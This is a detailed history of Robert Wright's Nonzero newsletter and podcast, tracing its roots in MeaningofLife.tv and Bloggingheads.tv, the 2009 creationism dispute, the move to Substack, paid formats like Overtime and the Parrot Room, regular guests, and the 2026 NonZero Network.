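# Robert Wright's Nonzero newsletter and podcast: a history from Bloggingheads.tv to Substack

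## What did Robert Wright build before the newsletter?

Nonzero is a newsletter and podcast that the American journalist and author Robert Wright publishes on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. Much of it covers world politics and artificial intelligence. In early December 2026, the episodes listed at Bloggingheads.tv included one on the American and Israeli elections with the Middle East specialist Daniel Levy, one on recent AI news with Liron Shapira of the show *Doom Debates*, and one with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. Bloggingheads.tv is much older than the newsletter. Wright co-founded it in 2005 to publish recorded webcam conversations, and by then he already had another video site, MeaningofLife.tv.

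Wright started as a magazine journalist. He joined *The Sciences* soon after Princeton, and Dike Blair, in *Interview with Robert Wright*, introduced him as a contributing editor at *The New Republic*, *Time* and *Slate*. His books made him better known. *The Moral Animal* (1994) explained evolutionary psychology to general readers. *Nonzero* (1999) argued that history has a direction, because societies keep finding new ways to gain by cooperating. *The Evolution of God* (2009) traced how ideas of God changed with political and economic circumstances, and *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017) made a secular case for meditation. According to *Robert Wright*, a short biography from New America, a think tank where he was a fellow, *The Evolution of God* was a Pulitzer finalist and Bill Clinton told White House staff to read *Nonzero*.

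### Non-zero-sum games and cognitive empathy

The title *Nonzero* comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses always cancel out. If two people play cards for $10, one wins $10 and the other loses $10. In a non-zero-sum game, gains and losses don't have to cancel out, so both players can win or both can lose.

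A budget fight between two political parties can be scored in invented points. If both give ground, each gains 3. If only one gives ground, it gains 1 and the other gains 5. If neither gives ground, the government shuts down and each loses 2. The combined totals are 6, 6 and −4. Each party would like the 5, but they share an interest in avoiding the shutdown. A party gains by holding out only if the other gives ground, so one that wrongly expects its opponent to do so can cause a shutdown that leaves both with their worst result.

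Wright worries about that kind of misreading. The statement of purpose at Bloggingheads.tv uses the same budget quarrel as an example, along with nuclear war, and explains that a common obstacle to the win-win outcome is the players' failure to see the situation as the other players see it. Wright calls the missing skill cognitive empathy. On *Robert Wright*, a page of interviews on Josh Summers's website, he defines it as "the ability to look at things from the perspective of other people". It does not require sharing their feelings or approving of what they do. On the same page, Wright complains of an "explain-excuse conflation", the habit of hearing any explanation of an action as an excuse for it. Someone with that habit will tend to avoid the explanation, and so will not learn what the other side wants or fears.

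### MeaningofLife.tv

Wright travelled to film conversations with scientists, philosophers and theologians for his first video site, MeaningofLife.tv, which had little to do with politics. He created it with a grant from the John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion, and technical help from Greg Dingle. The foundation's *Project to Foster Intellectual Humility and Counter the Psychology of Tribalism* quotes him describing the period as the "primordial ooze phase of streaming video". The online magazine *Slate* carried the interviews, as a reviewer at the religion website Beliefnet noted with approval.

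The site's own history, at MeaningofLife.tv, gives 2002 as its starting date, while Blair gives 2001. An archived copy shows that the site was online by 5 March 2002, so Wright may well have begun the work the year before. The earliest date in the site's surviving archive is 11 July 2003, which appears on interviews with the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne, the biologist Edward O. Wilson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. This is probably an upload date, since three long conversations in different places on one day seem unlikely. The topics listed under the interviews include free will, consciousness, the problem of evil and "quantum weirdness".

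The format had an obvious limit. Wright had to be in the room for every conversation.

### How Bloggingheads.tv worked

Wright launched Bloggingheads.tv on 1 November 2005 with Mickey Kaus, a journalist and blogger, and a third co-founder, Dingle. The idea came from long phone calls between Wright and Kaus. Kaus told The New York Sun, in *Two Bloggers Set Up a Web Site To Go Head to Head*, that he had always found the talks "more useful than anything I write". Viewers saw Kaus in California on one half of the screen and Wright in New Jersey on the other, with filing cabinets and air-conditioners behind them. Wright drank from a plastic cup and sometimes rolled his eyes.

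Carl Zimmer, a science writer who recorded talks for Bloggingheads.tv for two years without pay, described the process in *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools* (2009). Two speakers talked by telephone while filming themselves, then uploaded their recordings. The staff put the two videos side by side and divided the result into topics a few minutes long, with a link to each below the video, so viewers could skip to the part about Iran or the primaries. The site called this a "diavlog", a dialogue in the form of a video blog. Zimmer liked having an hour to talk instead of a sound bite, though it took him a while to get used to addressing a camera lens as if it were a person.

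Another effect, described in the Templeton Foundation's account, was that viewers spent as much time watching people listen as watching them talk, because the video did not cut between cameras. This mattered more when the two speakers disagreed, and the site often paired opponents, such as David Corn from the left and James Pinkerton from the right. Wright told Big Think that the internet was sorting people into groups that heard only what they already believed, and that Bloggingheads had turned out to counteract this "to some extent". He did not claim to have planned that effect, and he offered no evidence that it changed any viewer's mind.

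Most early conversations featured one or both founders. That changed after January 2007, when Bob Rosencrans, a cable television pioneer and the founding chairman of C-SPAN, which broadcasts the US Congress, invested in the site with a loose group of others. The money paid for a rapid expansion. From 24 October 2007, *The New York Times* ran selected segments among the opinion videos on its website. By then Kaus had stepped back from running the site to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he often linked to it from his blog. More than a thousand people eventually took part, mostly journalists, academics and bloggers. In 2010 Wright talked there with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI.

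### The 2009 dispute over creationism

Bloggingheads.tv set aside Saturdays for science, in a slot called Science Saturday. In the summer of 2009, the slot featured a conversation between Ronald Numbers, a historian of creationism, and Paul Nelson, who believes that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. Scientists who contributed to the site protested by email. The physicist Sean Carroll believed afterward that the staff had agreed to call the conversation a "failed experiment", and Zimmer understood that it would not happen again.

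A few weeks later the linguist John McWhorter interviewed Michael Behe, the best-known advocate of intelligent design, which holds that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. McWhorter is not a biologist, and he opened by praising Behe's latest book as important. The recording was then removed at McWhorter's request. Wright was on a silent meditation retreat at the time, according to a second Beliefnet post. He restored the interview four days after its removal, Christianity Today reported.

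Carroll and Zimmer had a conference call with Wright and his staff on 31 August. Both quit the site afterwards, and the astronomer Phil Plait and the biologist PZ Myers soon did the same.

Carroll set out his case in *Bye to Bloggingheads* (2009), on his blog Preposterous Universe. He was willing to hear people he disagreed with. A theologian who favoured intelligent design could talk about theology, and a sociologist could discuss intelligent design as a movement. But he would not accept a discussion of its scientific merits with someone who thought it had some, because no working biologist treats that as an open question. He argued that viewers who know nothing about a subject rely on the site to choose two people worth hearing. On the call, Wright had compared Bloggingheads to a television network, since nobody refuses to appear on a network because it once interviewed a creationist. Carroll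 thought it was more like a single programme, where each episode affects the reputation of the others.

Zimmer set a narrower test, that everyone in a discussion of science should rely on relevant peer-reviewed work. He had hoped to hear about a system of editorial oversight on the call, but did not. Plait, in *Bloggingheads*, equated treating creationism as science with treating Holocaust denial as history. Myers complained that soft questions made cranks look reasonable.

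Not every critic thought the two recordings equally bad. In *Bloggingheads' business plan* (2009), a writer for The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory, thought Numbers had done a fairly good job against Nelson and objected mainly to the Science Saturday label. The writer had nothing good to say about McWhorter and Behe, and thought the scientists were right to leave. The writer argued that a site like Bloggingheads has only the credibility it borrows from its guests, and that this one had lent the scientists' credibility to creationists.

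Wright replied in the comments under Carroll's post. He wrote that his staff had arranged both conversations without his knowledge, and that he would certainly not have approved both and probably would have approved neither. More than a year earlier, he had told them that Behe should appear only with a real expert in the relevant biology, and that such a conversation would probably lose a lay audience anyway. He had now told the staff to clear such bookings with him. He would not promise to keep creationists off the site for good. He could imagine questioning intelligent design advocates about their religious motives, and he would welcome a debate between Behe and the biologist Richard Dawkins. He was also annoyed that Carroll had left these points out of his account of the call. Zimmer denied that he or Carroll had misrepresented the call.

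This answers the charge of carelessness fairly well, but not Carroll's main objection. Wright conceded that the bookings broke his own rule and said what he had done about it. In an update to his post, Carroll wrote that he had never wanted a pledge. He had expected Wright to agree that viewers could count on neither speaker being a crackpot, and he concluded that Wright did not agree. A tougher interviewer would not have satisfied Carroll either, because he had no interest in questioning crackpots to find out their motives. Wright did have that interest, which is close to what he means by cognitive empathy. It helps explain why a phone call that Carroll had expected to resolve the dispute ended with two resignations.

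*Christianity Today* reported that the decision to repost the interview drove Carroll and Zimmer away. Their own posts contradict that. Carroll wrote that none of the scientists had asked for its removal, and Zimmer called the removal a bad decision too. The reposting did not satisfy Behe, who told the magazine that taking the interview down had already sent the message that the subject was beyond the pale.

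Wright later discussed the affair in a 75-minute recording, with a written summary in the site's forum, as Zimmer noted in *Robert Wright Speaks…* (2009). Science Saturday continued without the four until December 2011.

### The Nonzero Foundation and The Wright Show

In January 2012 the Nonzero Foundation, a nonprofit that Wright created, took over running Bloggingheads. The 2007 investors might eventually have earned a return on their money, but a nonprofit doesn't pay out profits. The site's page now lists Bob and Margie Rosencrans first among its "founding supporters".

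Bloggingheads.tv also reorganised into named shows in January 2012. Its archive lists the first episode of *Foreign Entanglements* on the 17th and of *Pros & Conn* on the 19th, and the economist Glenn Loury announced *The Glenn Show* on the 24th. Wright's conversation about Syria with the journalist Michael Young on 23 January still has the label "Worldwise". His next talk on Syria, with the site's United Nations correspondent Matthew Lee on 5 February, is listed under "Nonzero (The Wright Show)".

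The Wright Show, the interview programme that became the Nonzero podcast, seems to have begun between those two dates, but the exact day is unconfirmed. The double label is a reason for caution, since Wright did not rename the show until 2022 and someone must have relabelled old episodes after that.

The show came out under the foundation, and no separate backer is on record from 2012. In 2015 the Templeton Foundation gave $1 million to support Wright's position as a visiting professor at Union Theological Seminary in New York and his work for the public, including what he called a "resurrection" of MeaningofLife.tv. The new version opened in July 2015 and used webcams instead of travel, so other hosts could also record for it. Another Templeton grant began in 2019, for conversations on intellectual humility and tribalism. Wright told Templeton that rage between political tribes rests on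 cognitive biases that make each side believe it is right and the other depraved, and he recommended mindfulness meditation as one way to weaken those biases.

Bloggingheads dealt mainly with politics and world events, and MeaningofLife.tv with religion, philosophy and the more speculative parts of science. The Wright Show ran on both sites. In June 2018, Wright spoke with the physicist Brian Greene on MeaningofLife.tv about what a particle is. The division between the sites was never strict. MeaningofLife.tv's popular tags include "Donald Trump" as well as meditation and ethics. The site was still adding material in September 2021, when it posted a conversation between David Ottlinger and Cathy Young (2021).

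### What Bloggingheads anticipated

Wright announced in April 2022 that Bloggingheads was ending, although the website stayed up. Three years later, he discussed its history with Aryeh Cohen-Wade, a former staff member who had hosted the show *Culturally Determined* there. The summary of their talk that Wright published in *20 Years Ago, Bloggingheads Was a Trailblazer* describes the site and its technology as forerunners of later online media. In December 2025, he discussed the subject again with the podcaster Mike Pesca in *The Past and Future of Digital Media*, where the first listed topic is whether the two of them are "the godfathers of podcasting".

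The claim has some merit, since two people talking at length from their own homes, on a split screen, is now an ordinary podcast format. In an old passage on its page, Bloggingheads also predicted that viewers would one day watch all video, from the internet or elsewhere, on the big screen in the den.

Bloggingheads was early, but it did not become a large business. The published summaries of the two conversations give no reason for this, though the site's finances and staffing suggest part of the reason. It had fewer than ten employees, some contributors were unpaid, and its money came from a circle of sympathetic investors and later through a nonprofit. The format was also very easy to copy because it needed just two webcams and a phone line. Once YouTube and podcast apps could deliver such conversations to anyone, a host with a following had little need of Wright's site to reach an audience.

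## How did the newsletter begin and absorb the podcast?

Wright started the newsletter in 2017 under another name, while he was still running Bloggingheads.tv and hosting The Wright Show. The podcast took the newsletter's name in 2022.

### Mindful Resistance

Wright thought of the phrase "Mindful Resistance" on a meditation retreat in the spring of 2017, a few months after Donald Trump became US president. Trump's opponents had begun to call themselves "the resistance", and Wright worried that some of them were too quick to react and too prone to exaggerate. He told Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, that Trump wanted enemies who seemed not to respect his voters, so anyone who called those voters racists was helping him.

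The Mindful Resistance Newsletter came out on Saturdays, opening with a brief summary of the week's big news and ending with links to background reading. Wright wanted the summary to be enough for a reader who had taken the week off from the news. When Trump did something outrageous, Wright asked at the weekly staff meeting whether the "regular resistance" would publicise it well enough without them. He thought they had to report Trump's claim that he could end birthright citizenship by executive order, because it matters when a president asserts such a power. He thought another outburst about "fake news" mattered less. But he called that a tough example, because someone caught up in Trump's story about the media had apparently just sent a mail bomb to a news outlet. He also wanted room for neglected stories such as the Saudi-led war in Yemen.

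These events date the interview to about the end of October 2018. Tricycle reported that the newsletter had more than 11,000 followers and had started more than a year earlier, so the first issue probably came out between the spring and autumn of 2017.

### The 2019 renaming

Wright renamed the newsletter Nonzero in September 2019. He moved it to Substack at the same time, hoping to reach more people. Tricycle dates the announcement to 16 September, but in the first NonZero Newsletter he mentions the 9/11 anniversary as an event of "this week", so he probably wrote it a few days before the 16th.

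He also dropped the news summary, called The Week. He was proud of it and some readers valued it, but many had told him they skipped it, and it took a lot of his time. The old newsletter had included pieces that other people wrote and he edited. Now he would write every item himself, three weekends a month, with August off. He admitted he didn't have a clear idea what the newsletter would look like in a few months.

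Wright explained the new name by discussing John Bolton, whom Trump had fired as national security adviser that Tuesday. Wright believed that technology was drawing countries into more non-zero-sum games, and that Bolton played them badly or failed to notice them. His examples were treaties on nuclear, biological, space and cyber weapons, agreements on climate change, and international courts that settle disputes over borders and trade. He wrote that Bolton had made a career of sabotaging such agreements and courts. Bolton had also championed the 2003 invasion of Iraq and called for the bombing of North Korea and Iran. Wright pointed out that both sides can lose a war, and he thought Bolton was as blind to that as to the chance that both sides could win.

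Wright even considered Bolton a better symbol of zero-sum thinking than Trump. Trump's vanity could sometimes serve peace, since the thought of a Nobel Prize might send him to Korea to negotiate. More often, Trump won attention by making one group feel threatened by another, but Wright saw that as cynicism. Bolton sincerely believed that his own side was right and that an adversary's view was not worth studying.

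This connected the newsletter's old name to its new one. In Wright's view, Trump deserved resistance because he was wrecking chances for countries to cooperate and stirring up hostility that made cooperation harder still. Both problems would outlast Trump, so he called resisting him "a battle in a larger war". Mindfulness could help in both the battle and the war by weakening tribal biases and making Trump's opponents more careful and therefore more effective. The larger war was also why so much of the old newsletter had dealt with American blunders abroad or with Trump-like politicians in other countries.

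The argument is coherent, but the portrait of Bolton shows little cognitive empathy. Wright never considers why a sensible person might distrust treaties, for example because a rival could cheat. He attributes Bolton's record to Bolton's character, the kind of explanation he warns people against when they judge an adversary. He ends with the joke that the relationship between "the John Boltons of the world" and the world's welfare is close to zero-sum.

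The new schedule lasted only a few months. In early 2020, in the NonZero Newsletter's *Ending war via algorithm*, Wright announced a two-month experiment in publishing at irregular times, partly so he could comment on events sooner. By January 2021 the newsletter was coming out about once a month.

### The Apocalypse Aversion Project

Soon after Joe Biden succeeded Trump, Wright announced a paid edition with a more definite purpose, which would cost $6 a month and appear at least twice a week. In the NonZero Newsletter's *Introducing the Apocalypse Aversion Project*, he argued that people in many countries, including America, were caught up in "mind-warping tribal combat" and were ignoring threats to the whole planet. He did not expect Biden's election to change that, because he thought Trump was only a symptom.

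Wright did not list the threats in that announcement, but he named them later in 2021, when he talked to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. In that episode, *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, which The Wright Show also carried, he mentioned climate change and a nuclear arms race. He also expected new arms races in biological weapons, weapons in space, human genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. The last two were not among his 2019 examples. He called the project's title "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", though less so than he would have liked.

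All these problems are non-zero-sum games. The average country gains from making sacrifices to limit climate change if others make them too. Two countries in an arms race can both save money and reduce the risk of catastrophe if both hold back. One item in the launch issue applied the same reasoning to Covid-19. The budget of COVAX, which distributed vaccines to poorer countries, was less than $10 billion, while the latest US defence bill authorised nearly $8 billion for 96 fighter planes. Wright argued that the pandemic could bring down weak states, and that terrorism tends to grow in such states. Delaying the planes and paying for vaccines might therefore make Americans safer.

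Wright told Wiblin that working out mutually beneficial policies would not be enough, because countries were too suspicious of one another to adopt them. He said the United States was also too divided to agree to anything ambitious, and one of its main political factions distrusted international institutions. He traced both the suspicion abroad and the division at home to what he calls the psychology of tribalism, which includes rage and hatred but also quieter biases, such as people's tendency to think they have better grievances than the other side.

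Wright thought one of these biases, attribution error, got too little attention. An onlooker may decide that a stranger who is rude to a shop assistant is a rude person, but assume that a friend who does the same has had a bad day. The pattern reverses for good behaviour, so the onlooker assumes that a rival who does something generous is showing off. Wright believed that the same habit helped start the First World War, because governments saw their own troop movements as defensive and their opponents' as preparations for attack. A government that thinks this way may strike first.

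Wiblin doubted that Wright could do much about it. He said people have urged one another to be thoughtful and forgiving throughout recorded history, so someone choosing a career would need a new approach. He suggested concentrating on presidents and other decision-makers, perhaps by getting them to meditate. Wright didn't want the world's fate to depend on that, and said people could in principle use mindfulness for bad ends. He wanted to include programmes that teach cognitive empathy, which would also make people better negotiators. He argued that even a small chance of success gave the work a high expected value, because success would be so valuable.

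An expected return is the value of success multiplied by its probability, so even when success would be hugely valuable, someone choosing a career has to consider how much their own work would raise the probability. Wright didn't estimate that. His remark about negotiators answers Wiblin better, because it gives people a selfish reason to learn the skill even if they have no interest in saving the world.

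As an example of cognitive empathy, Wright told Wiblin that Russia's recent massing of troops on the Ukrainian border seemed to be a response to Ukrainian troop movements. He said this did not justify the build-up, but the build-up did not mean that Russia was planning to attack, and the troops had since withdrawn. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Wright may still have been right about the earlier build-up, but the invasion shows that a plausible account of a government's fears can make that government seem less dangerous than it is. In April 2022, according to Bloggingheads.tv, he recorded a reply to critics who said that his efforts to understand Russia's perspective had led him to overlook the Ukrainians'.

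Wright wanted the project to produce "something coherent", which might be a book, a movement or a website of resources ranging from policy proposals to self-help. He believed that trying to save the world and becoming a happier person go together if people approach them in the right way. A book, *The God Test*, appeared in 2026. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* (2026) describes it as an argument that artificial intelligence calls for new forms of international governance and a broader moral perspective. That is close to the project's theme, but it is unclear whether Wright counts the book as its result. The project was still under discussion in November 2026, in a video call that Wright (2026) held with members.

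### The end of Bloggingheads and The Wright Show's new name

At first the newsletter and the podcast were clearly separate. An undated job advertisement, which must date from between January 2021 and summer 2022, lists the newsletter, the two video sites and The Wright Show as different parts of Wright's work. In *Nonzero is hiring!*, Wright puts the newsletter's circulation at 21,000, almost double the 2018 figure if "followers" and "circulation" mean the same thing.

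The newsletter and podcast were already starting to overlap. The newsletter carried the Parrot Room, the paid continuation of Wright's weekly talk with Mickey Kaus, while the free part stayed in The Wright Show's feed. In August 2021 Wright spent a weekend learning to use editing software, and he released his next issue, *Reasons to calm down about the Delta variant* (2021), in audio and video as well as in writing.

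On 27 April 2022, Wright announced the end of Bloggingheads while he was a guest on Bill Scher and Matt Lewis's *The DMZ*, one of the site's political shows. He said that "the era in which Bloggingheads makes sense is kinda over". The remaining shows would move to platforms of their own.

The new name followed in early July. In an issue called "The Golden Age of Blogging (and now)", Wright explained in *Robert Wright's Nonzero* that the Bloggingheads YouTube channel had become the Nonzero channel and that The Wright Show's feed was now Robert Wright's Nonzero. The NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap* (2022), which lists the year's titles in order, places this issue directly after Wright, Corn and Kaus's *The Trump Problem's Persistence* (2022), a conversation dated 5 July. Later that summer, Wright wrote in *Polarization in the Post-Blog Age (cont'd)* that he had changed the name because Bloggingheads,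 after several changes, had become "sufficiently different from its ancestral form to warrant a new name".

Wright marked the occasion by interviewing early Bloggingheads guests, including the columnist Ross Douthat, who had first appeared in 2006. Douthat said that bloggers gained readers by quoting opponents at length and attacking them, because the opponents would reply and send their own readers over, whereas Substack writers need paying subscribers, who tend to agree with them already. Wright accepted this and said that many of the most profitable podcasts preach to the choir.

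Bloggingheads had prided itself on its diversity of views, but Wright was taking its successor to a platform that, by his own account, rewards argument less. Douthat still thought social media was probably better with Substack than without it. Wright also kept inviting people who disagreed with him, and in the same year he debated Ukraine with the columnist Bret Stephens and with the economist Anders Åslund.

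By the end of that summer he was also releasing recordings of his essays, under titles that began "Listen to This Essay". He gave a "State of the Podcast Address" in late August and published "Big Newsletter News!" about a month later. The new names had already been in use since July.

After the announcement, the Bloggingheads website became less of a network. Three of the ten most recent videos on the site at the time featured other hosts without Wright. Some shows without him continued, and in December 2024 the site listed a foreign policy discussion between Andrew Day and Connor Echols. On 2 March 2026, Bloggingheads.tv (2026) listed ten conversations from the previous six weeks, and nine of the descriptions name Wright.

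### Why sources give different starting dates

Nonzero has several possible starting dates because Wright began its parts at different times. He published the first Mindful Resistance newsletter in 2017, adopted the name Nonzero and moved to Substack in 2019, launched the paid edition in 2021 and gave the podcast its present name in 2022. *NonZero Newsletter*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, says the newsletter was "founded 7 years ago", or about 2019. *Robert Wright's Nonzero* on Apple Podcasts dates the podcast from 2012 because the feed includes old episodes of The Wright Show.

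Substack adds to the confusion by showing the current podcast name on older pages. The Delta variant issue of August 2021 now carries the heading "Robert Wright's Nonzero", which Wright adopted eleven months later. The NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap* (2020) lists recorded conversations, including one with Andrew Sullivan about dogs, among the written issues. Wright may have added those recordings later, so the list does not prove that the newsletter was already publishing podcasts in 2020.

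The best start date for the newsletter is 2017. Wright presented the 2019 issue as a new version of an existing publication, welcoming readers to "the newsletter formerly known as the Mindful Resistance Newsletter".

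## What do subscribers pay for, and which formats recur?

When Wright announced the paid edition in January 2021, he admitted in the NonZero Newsletter that it had no paying subscribers yet. Readers who didn't pay the $6 a month would still get an issue about once a month. He didn't know what the paid issues would look like, but he listed possibilities including rants, sermons, summaries of research and "less astute essays". He planned to keep whatever readers told him was working.

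Some people already supported Wright through the membership site Patreon, either by donating to the Nonzero Foundation or by paying for the Parrot Room, his after-hours podcast with Mickey Kaus. Wright offered both groups free benefits connected with the new edition. Newsletter subscribers would also get the Parrot Room.

According to the NonZero Newsletter's About page, members now get every article and essay in full, including the members-only part of The Earthling, the Friday edition. They also get Overtime, the last part of many podcast episodes, along with audio versions of some essays, early access to some conversations and occasional Zoom calls with Wright. The wait for everyone else can be only a few days. In autumn 2022, members got a conversation about China with Hal Brands and Michael Beckley first, and the public version came out after one more Earthling and one more conversation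 with Kaus.

The latest price on record, from Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters, is still $6 a month or $60 a year. The entry is undated, but it refers to the "Nonzero podcast", so it must have been written after the renaming in July 2022.

Wright now publishes more often than the twice a week he promised in 2021, though many of the posts are recordings. The newsletter's archive has twelve posts from 3 to 24 November 2026, or nearly four a week. Seven are new podcast episodes and three are written pieces. The other two are a recording of a members' call and an old Overtime segment that Wright made free.

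### Where the free part stops

*Is AI a Form of Life?*, a 2026 conversation between Wright and the psychologist Paul Bloom, is typical. Wright explains why he has become more worried about artificial intelligence, and after 28 minutes the two begin to debate whether it is time to "REALLY freak out". At 43:46 they say they are heading to Overtime, and the free recording ends at 45:17.

In this episode's Overtime segment, paying subscribers hear the end of the main debate, which free listeners miss. Wright and Bloom then discuss the writing style of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a classicist's criticism of Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey*. Subscribers can play the whole recording on the website or copy the address of a private feed into a podcast app.

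The length of the free part varies. When Wright talked with Mike Pesca in December 2025, the free part lasted about 66 minutes and Overtime lasted more than half an hour. Overtime began with losing subscribers over Israel and ended with what works on Substack. Wright sometimes opens an Overtime segment to everyone later, as he did on 5 November 2026 with a 73-minute debate with Jeremie Harris about AI and China.

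Members can also talk to Wright directly. He held a Zoom call with them on 14 November 2026 about AI and the newsletter's mission, and posted the 84-minute recording six days later. He had held another call in April. One member, Jeremy Eliosoff, appeared on the podcast that spring. He leads the Canadian branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt in AI development.

### Mickey Kaus and the Parrot Room

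The free part of Wright's weekly conversation with Kaus was mostly about politics, and Wright called the Parrot Room its "paywalled sequel". The two appear nearly every week in the NonZero Newsletter's list of 2022 titles, with Parrot Room episodes named "Effective Parrotism" and "The Silence of the Parrots", among others.

The free part usually advertised the paid one. On 17 February 2023, Wright and Kaus talked for about an hour and then previewed the Parrot Room's topics, which included hip-hop, new documents about Jeffrey Epstein and Kaus's idea for Wright's next book. The paid part could be longer than the free one. In the 2022 episode *Parrot Room: When the dogma catches the karma*, the two talked for almost two hours and 23 minutes. They discussed the FBI, whether Pakistan was disintegrating, and whether the Copacabana scene in *Goodfellas* is the longest tracking shot in film.

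Wright and Kaus (2023) ended *Biden Bets on Ukraine*, their free conversation of 8 September, with a "big announcement" that they were giving up the weekly show. The Parrot Room episode that followed was titled "All Good Parrots Come to an End".

In the comments on the NonZero Newsletter, one subscriber wrote that the show had been an important reason for paying and asked whether it could continue once a month. Another said they would miss the "marathon" Parrot Room sessions but were glad that Wright would keep a Friday podcast, and hoped for more about AI. These comments don't show how many people cancelled. But Wright was taking a risk, because Kaus had been part of the paid edition since its first day, and some people were still paying for the Parrot Room separately on Patreon.

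The last regular pair came out in early October 2023, ending with "Parrot Sings Swan Song". Kaus came back five times in 2024, mostly to discuss the presidential election. The website still has a Parrot Room archive.

### The Earthling and its companion shows

The Friday edition was originally called The Week in Blob. "The Blob" is an unflattering nickname for the US foreign policy establishment, and the edition covered the damage Wright believed it was doing around the world. He renamed the edition The Earthling on 7 January 2022. In *Introducing The Earthling!*, Wright (2022) promised to keep criticizing the Blob, but he wanted to write more broadly about threats to humanity and what people could do about them.

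Wright explained the change through the new logo, which showed a muscular art deco figure and an astrolabe, an old instrument for finding one's position from the sky. He thought art deco expressed hope about the future. The muscles stood for the strength people waste by fighting one another, and the astrolabe stood for the effort to understand where humanity is.

Free readers of that first issue got Wright's introduction and the beginning of an item on American nuclear weapons. The text stopped just before a quotation from Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy expert, so readers had to pay to see how Wright's argument ended.

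In early 2023 Wright added a spoken version of the Earthling. In the NonZero Newsletter's titles, it appears first as "NZN Discussion" and then, from the spring, as "Earthling Unplugged". In *Israel-Palestine and Tribal Biases*, recorded on 10 November 2023, Wright and Andrew Day discussed items from that day's Earthling. The first 20 minutes were free. The show gave Wright a Friday conversation after Kaus left, but its subjects came from the written edition.

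Earthling Unplugged last appears in November 2024. NonZero World began soon afterwards, and the guests on its first three episodes were Bassam Barabandi on Syria, James Carden on Trump's appointments and Anatol Lieven on ending the war in Ukraine. The show seems to have been short-lived, since the NonZero Newsletter's titles for January to May 2026 include no episodes under that name.

The Earthling is harder to trace after May 2023, when Wright stopped putting its name in the titles of written issues. It still had its own section on the website in November 2026.

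### The regular guests

Bloom took over much of Kaus's role. He recorded four conversations with Wright in 2023, three of them after the final Parrot Room, and then 21 in 2024, according to the NonZero Newsletter's list for that year. Like the Kaus conversations, these range widely, and one from 2024 is titled "Elon, Sex, AI, and Free Will (among other things)". Bloom is a psychologist, and he and Wright also discuss subjects such as empathy and the work of Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement.

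Nikita Petrov, a Russian artist and writer, was already illustrating the newsletter in January 2021. He became a regular podcast guest because of the war in Ukraine. Wright recorded "A Russian's View of Ukraine" with him in February 2022 and three more conversations that year, on what Russians were thinking and who was to blame for the state of their country. The format was an exercise in cognitive empathy, since listeners heard how the war looked to a Russian, though Petrov later left Russia and could hardly represent everyone there. He appeared six times between January and May 2026, by which time the subjects had widened to include Trump, Iran and AI.

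Derek Davison and Daniel Bessner host *American Prestige*, a podcast on world affairs, and usually join Wright together. The three first recorded a conversation for Nonzero in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel. They recorded six more in 2024, most of them about Gaza, and at least three in the first five months of 2026. In November 2026 Bessner came alone to discuss his book *Imperialist Realism*.

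Wright also regularly debates the journalist Eli Lake. They debated Ukraine in 2022, Israel and the Palestinians in 2023, antisemitism in 2024 and the Iran war in 2026. These debates continue the Bloggingheads practice of pairing people who disagree, though Wright is now always one of the pair.

### The NonZero Network

On 19 February 2026 Wright launched the NonZero Network, a group of Substack newsletters that offer discounts to one another's readers. Wright (2026), in *Announcing the NonZero Network*, named five founding members:

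- Paul Bloom's *Small Potatoes*
- Derek Davison's *Foreign Exchanges*, on world affairs
- Mark Leon Goldberg's *Global Dispatches*, on foreign policy and the United Nations
- Kaiser Kuo's *Sinica*, on China
- Glenn Loury's *The Glenn Show*, which was once part of Bloggingheads

All five had been on Nonzero several times. The network's home page also lists a sixth newsletter, Peter Beinart's *The Beinart Notebook*. That page is dated 20 May 2019, which can't be when the network began, because Wright had not yet moved to Substack.

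A paying Nonzero subscriber can buy a year of any member newsletter at half price. Nonzero and that newsletter split the money evenly, so Nonzero earns money from these sales without writing anything extra. The offer also works in the other direction, as Davison told his readers in *Foreign Exchanges*. His subscribers can buy a year of Nonzero, normally $60, for $30. Each newsletter then gets $15 before fees, which is a quarter of Nonzero's normal price. Nonzero gains if the reader would not otherwise have subscribed, but loses money if the reader was about to pay full price.

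Wright was open about wanting the income. His larger argument was that readers can no longer easily tell which "independent" media are independent. His example was *The Free Press*, a Substack newsletter founded by Bari Weiss. He wrote that it had many millions of dollars from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from billionaires such as David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He compared small newsletters to family shops among Walmarts and Amazons. He argued that they also had to compete with AI-driven media that exist only to hold people's attention, and that a group of writers who vouched for one another could help readers find what was worth reading.

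The members don't share an ideology, and Wright doubted that they all agreed on any major policy question. He chose them for their honesty, careful reasoning and views that readers might otherwise miss.

Wright's own history complicates his argument about investors. Bloggingheads expanded in 2007 with money from Bob Rosencrans and others, and Wright has never suggested that this compromised it. Sacks was also a guest on Nonzero in 2022, for an episode about the Blob. Wright's complaint seems to be about very large sums from backers with strong political aims, but he doesn't say how much money, or what kind of backer, would disqualify a newsletter. A writer without investors also depends more on subscribers, who can leave when they dislike an opinion, as the Overtime discussion with Pesca about losing subscribers over Israel shows. Half-price offers might help a little by letting readers try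 someone they disagree with for less money, though Wright has published no figures on how many do.

The network also promised all Nonzero subscribers, free and paid, a weekly digest of highlights from member newsletters and a few others. Readers could opt out of the digest and keep the rest of the newsletter. The digest soon stopped appearing weekly. The post titles from January to May 2026 include only four digests, all from the early weeks of the Iran war, and the posts of 3 to 24 November include none.

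### Audience and staff

The only exact audience figure from Wright himself is a circulation of 21,000, which he gave in an undated job notice. He probably published the notice in 2021, since it isn't among the newsletter's titles for 2022.

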